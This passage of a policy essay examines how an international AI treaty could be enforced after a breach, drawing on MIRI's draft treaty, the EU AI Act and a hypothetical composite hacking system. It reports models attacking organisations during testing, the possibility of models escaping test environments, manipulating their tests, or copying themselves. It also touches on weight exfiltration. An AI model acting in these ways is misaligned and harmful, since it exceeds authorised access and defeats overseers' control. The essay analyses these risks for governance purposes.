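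Compulsory insurance would at least compensate victims without settling who was at fault, and insurers could refuse to cover agents with poor controls. But insurers would struggle to set premiums, because an agent's risk depends on which other agents it will interact with. Insurance also does little for a treaty meant to prevent a capability from existing.

It may be more useful to put the duty on whoever runs the network. The operator of an agent market can see the pattern of requests that none of the four owners sees, and could test groups of agents that often work together. An AI treaty could also require governments to supervise the agent markets in their countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires each member to make sure that toxic chemicals on its territory serve only permitted purposes, so a government that never checks can be at fault even if nobody has identified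 a culprit.

Neither duty would cover agents that find each other through open protocols instead of a market. If their owners were in four different countries, each government would see one lawful agent sending messages abroad.

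## What can be done after a breach

Once investigators notice a forbidden AI system, someone has to find out who is responsible for it, prove that it exceeded the agreed limit, order those responsible to stop running it, check that they have stopped, and penalize the breach heavily enough to deter others. All of this is harder for a composite system whose suppliers, assembler and users are in different countries.

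Suppose a treaty forbids any AI system, whether one model or several, that can break into a well-defended network without human help. A firm in Singapore builds such a system from three permitted models. It pays an American company and a Chinese company for access to two of them, and runs the third, an open-weight French model, on rented servers in Malaysia. A customer in Brazil then uses the system to break into a hospital's network in Canada.

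### Finding out who is responsible

Canadian investigators would probably trace the attack to the Malaysian servers first. They would need the hosting company's records to find the Singaporean firm, the firm's records to find the customer, and the American and Chinese companies' logs to learn what their models did. They would also need Brazil's help to reach the customer, so any of five governments could delay the investigation or refuse to cooperate.

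Two cases from the summer of 2026 were much simpler because, in each, an AI company was running its own model and acknowledged what had happened. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, and that Anthropic said its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. A government with a secret system would be unlikely to acknowledge such an incident.

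Treaties bind governments, so finding the firm doesn't settle which country broke the treaty. Singapore is the obvious answer, but Malaysia hosted part of the system and France let a company publish one of the models. MIRI's draft addresses a similar problem with forbidden research, which Scher and colleagues illustrate with a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The draft forbids every government to fund, host or supply such research, so each is responsible for its own part. Drafters could extend this rule to forbidden systems, but only for governments that knew or should have known about the system. Without that limit, France would be in breach because a stranger downloaded a lawful model.

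### Proving that the system crossed the line

Inspectors can prove that a training run was oversized just by showing how much computation it used, but to prove a breach by the Singaporean system, they would have to run it and show that it can break into a test network. By then it may no longer exist in the same form, because the American and Chinese companies may have updated their models and the firm can delete its scaffold in seconds. A treaty could require suppliers to keep old versions of their models for a year, and assemblers to keep dated copies of their scaffolds. Storage would cost little, but every stored model is another copy that somebody could steal.

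Some of the best evidence may come from spies and whistleblowers, but MIRI's draft treaty protects them poorly. The treaty's agency, the Coalition Technical Body, must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If an engineer reported a secret Chinese data centre, the report would go to the Chinese government. The same article requires the agency to protect whistleblowers' identities, so the two clauses conflict. Drafters could fix this by letting the agency withhold from an accused government anything that might identify a source.

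### Why a finished model is hard to stop

The American and Chinese companies could close the firm's accounts within minutes, which makes this composite system easier to interrupt than a single model running on its owner's chips. But the firm could replace their models with others, and nobody can cut off its access to the French model, because it has its own copy.

Deleting a model doesn't solve the problem either. Barnett explains that developers train with many copies of the weights on different hardware and save more along the way, so a model exists in many places before training ends. Even with tamper-proof logs, somebody could extract the weights through a side-channel attack, which recovers data from physical signals such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

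Inspections would also give a violator time to move a model. Under MIRI's draft, a government has 24 hours to open a suspected site to inspectors. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time, but the violator could still send the model's weights out over a network. A terabyte, about the size of a leading open model, takes 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit connection and 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit one.

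Whoever received the copy could run it on the 16 H100s that the draft lets anyone keep undeclared. To stop a dangerous model after training, governments would therefore have to find small sets of chips as well as large data centres, and either monitor them for forbidden work or check that they run only approved models. Barnett concludes that it would be far easier never to train such a model.

A breach is harder to contain if the developer publishes the model's weights. If a developer has shared a model with only a few people, the authorities might stop it from spreading further, though they couldn't be sure that they had. Barnett thinks that once thousands of people have downloaded it, preventing its use could be effectively impossible. A model that could also obtain computing power and copy itself would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report on countermeasures as extreme as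 shutting down the global internet, and even those might fail.

Open weights let outside researchers examine models and let smaller countries run AI without depending on foreign companies. But nobody can undo their publication, so any testing has to happen before release. Even careful testing might not prevent the Singaporean case, because the French model could have been harmless when its developer released it and only later become part of a forbidden system.

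Barnett ranks 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | Losses |
|---|---|
| Reversible | States refuse verification; deterrence is weak; AI companies gain political influence; operators defeat chip monitoring |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new ones; distributed training improves; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes |
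| Almost impossible | Training methods improve; new approaches or longer inference make AI more capable; somebody develops a dangerous model, releases one, or releases one that can operate by itself |

The ranking is a matter of judgement, but it seems broadly right. Most of the reversible losses are political, while the nearly irreversible ones involve models and methods that already exist. A government that starts enforcing its rules two years late can correct its policy, but it can't take back the models that developers released in the meantime or a published method for combining models.

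### Fines and orders under existing laws

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator stronger powers than any other law now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, ask for access to test a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion. The powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

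The Commission has used only the mildest of these powers so far. Its AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's hacking incidents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December the Commission said it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that formal investigations could begin that month or in January.

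The incidents may also reveal a gap in the law. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question about models that escape a test environment. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the Act does not apply, the Commission may have to wait until a model is on the market. By then the weights will already exist, and somebody may have copied them.

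The Commission would have even less power over the composite system in the example. It could question the French developer, but the Singaporean firm supplies a system, not a model, and has no European customers. A proposed amendment, still under negotiation in May 2026, would put the AI Office in charge of AI systems built on general-purpose models, but only where one company makes both the model and the system. Christoph also warns that the office has too few staff, and cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

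American state fines are much smaller than the EU's. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and New York's maximum for a first violation is also $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue, compared with 3 per cent in the EU.

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the amount, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the gain from the breach. If a breach is worth $2 billion and the company has a 50 per cent chance of paying the fine, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion. The EU could impose that only on a company with a turnover above $133 billion. For most developers, the threat of losing the European market is probably a stronger deterrent. Neither threat would do much to stop a government's own secret project.

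### The draft treaty's ladder

MIRI's draft sets out increasingly severe responses to a suspected breach:

1. **Consultation.** A government that suspects a breach notifies the accused government, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days.
2. **Challenge inspection.** The Executive Council (at first just the United States and China) can order one at short notice. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.
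3. **Council measures.** If the Council finds a breach, it can require extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.
4. **Protective actions.** A government can sabotage AI development with cyberattacks, seize chips or attack data centres. These are a last resort, and outside emergencies they should come after measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

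The deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but a large computing cluster could exceed the draft's limit for a training run before they pass. If a government consulted first and the Council then approved an inspection immediately, inspectors could have to wait six days. In that time, 100,000 hidden H100s could perform about 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 51 times the limit. A thousand H100s could reach only about half the limit. A government with credible information can immediately request an inspection without consulting first, and probably should if the site is large.

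Force has worked against buildings and machines. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones have hit three data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex and considerably damaged Russia's AI programme. A similar attack could interrupt a training run that needs thousands of chips in one place.

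Attacking the Malaysian servers would be a poor way to stop the Singaporean system. They may also hold other customers' data, and the firm could rent replacements elsewhere within hours. The draft requires an attacker to name its targets and say what would end the attack. But for a composite system, the attacker would want assurance that nobody was still running that combination of models, and no inspector could give it.

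### When the accused has a veto

The ladder could work well against a third country. The United States and China could agree on an inspection, cut off the country's supply of chips and persuade others to join in. The ladder works much less well if one of them accuses the other, because the Council can order an inspection or find a breach only if both agree.

Any member with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project may take protective actions without the Council's prior approval, if they are necessary and proportionate. The Council reviews these actions afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. So China could use its veto to block an American request to inspect a Chinese data centre, even though inspection is the response most likely to clear up a misunderstanding. The draft might still permit the United States to sabotage the data centre, which is the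 most dangerous response.

Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reversed the convention's rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. An AI treaty could keep that rule with a larger council, or deny the accused a vote. Either change would make inspections more credible, although both powers might then refuse to sign. The convention's members have never requested a challenge inspection, even though its rule makes inspections hard to block.

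Either power could also leave the treaty. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such terms are hard to enforce, and point out that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It seems unlikely that the United States or China would hand over its data centres to comply with a treaty it was leaving. In practice, the main deterrent for each would be the prospect that the other would leave too and resume the race.

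### Could an agreement work without trust?

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries don't need trust, or even shared values, to cooperate, because neither benefits from losing control of AI. Wagman, an AI policy specialist who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering agency, proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs and how to respond. The signs might include AI doing much more AI research by itself, models trying to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If one appeared, the countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development before the dangerous ability arrived.

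Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and costly enough that complying makes sense. Suppose G is what a country gains by cheating successfully, C is what it loses if caught, and p is the chance that others catch it in time. Compliance pays when

p × C > (1 − p) × G

The loss has to be more than four times the gain if p is 20 per cent, but only just over a quarter of the gain if p is 80 per cent. Better detection can therefore make up for fairly weak punishment, which is encouraging for a treaty whose members can veto each other's sanctions.

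But many of these warning signs would appear inside companies or secret programmes, and a government that wanted to continue could deny having seen them. Detection also has to come early, because a later penalty would not deter a country that believed superintelligence would put it beyond anyone's power to punish. Wagman replies that the signs should trigger a pause well before that point. Barnett adds that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust.

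Others doubt that either the United States or China would accept limits now. Mahmood argues that earlier arms control agreements were between equals, or came after the weaker side decided that it couldn't win. By the estimates Mahmood cites, American AI companies are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and policymakers in Washington want to extend the lead to up to two years before negotiating. They hope that China will then prefer a quick deal to a worse one later. But China might conclude that a treaty would make its inferiority permanent.

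The history is a little more mixed, since Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty even though it gave Japan a lower limit on battleships than Britain or the United States. Mahmood thinks a deal is still possible, because China's spy chief has warned that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, but propose building up to the treaty in stages, starting with measures such as sharing information. That seems more promising than waiting two years for a better bargaining position, since by then developers may have trained or released models that nobody can withdraw.

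Another objection is that strict enforcement could be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. Two governments would control the Council, see all the inspectors' information and deny AI chips to countries that stayed out. They could use these powers to protect their own companies. Scher and colleagues answer that racing to superintelligence would concentrate power even more, and they suggest shared control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. Their reply would be more convincing if the draft gave other countries a vote.

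The risk of war is harder to answer. The draft bans using protective actions to seize territory or change a government, and members promise not to retaliate against protective actions that are measured. A nuclear power whose data centre had just been destroyed might not keep that promise. The evidence of a breach could also be wrong, as the evidence was when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that didn't exist. Scher and colleagues think an openly stated threat is more likely to deter, so members are less likely to have to carry it out. That may be true for a small country with one conspicuous data centre, but between the United States and China, a mistaken attack could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent.
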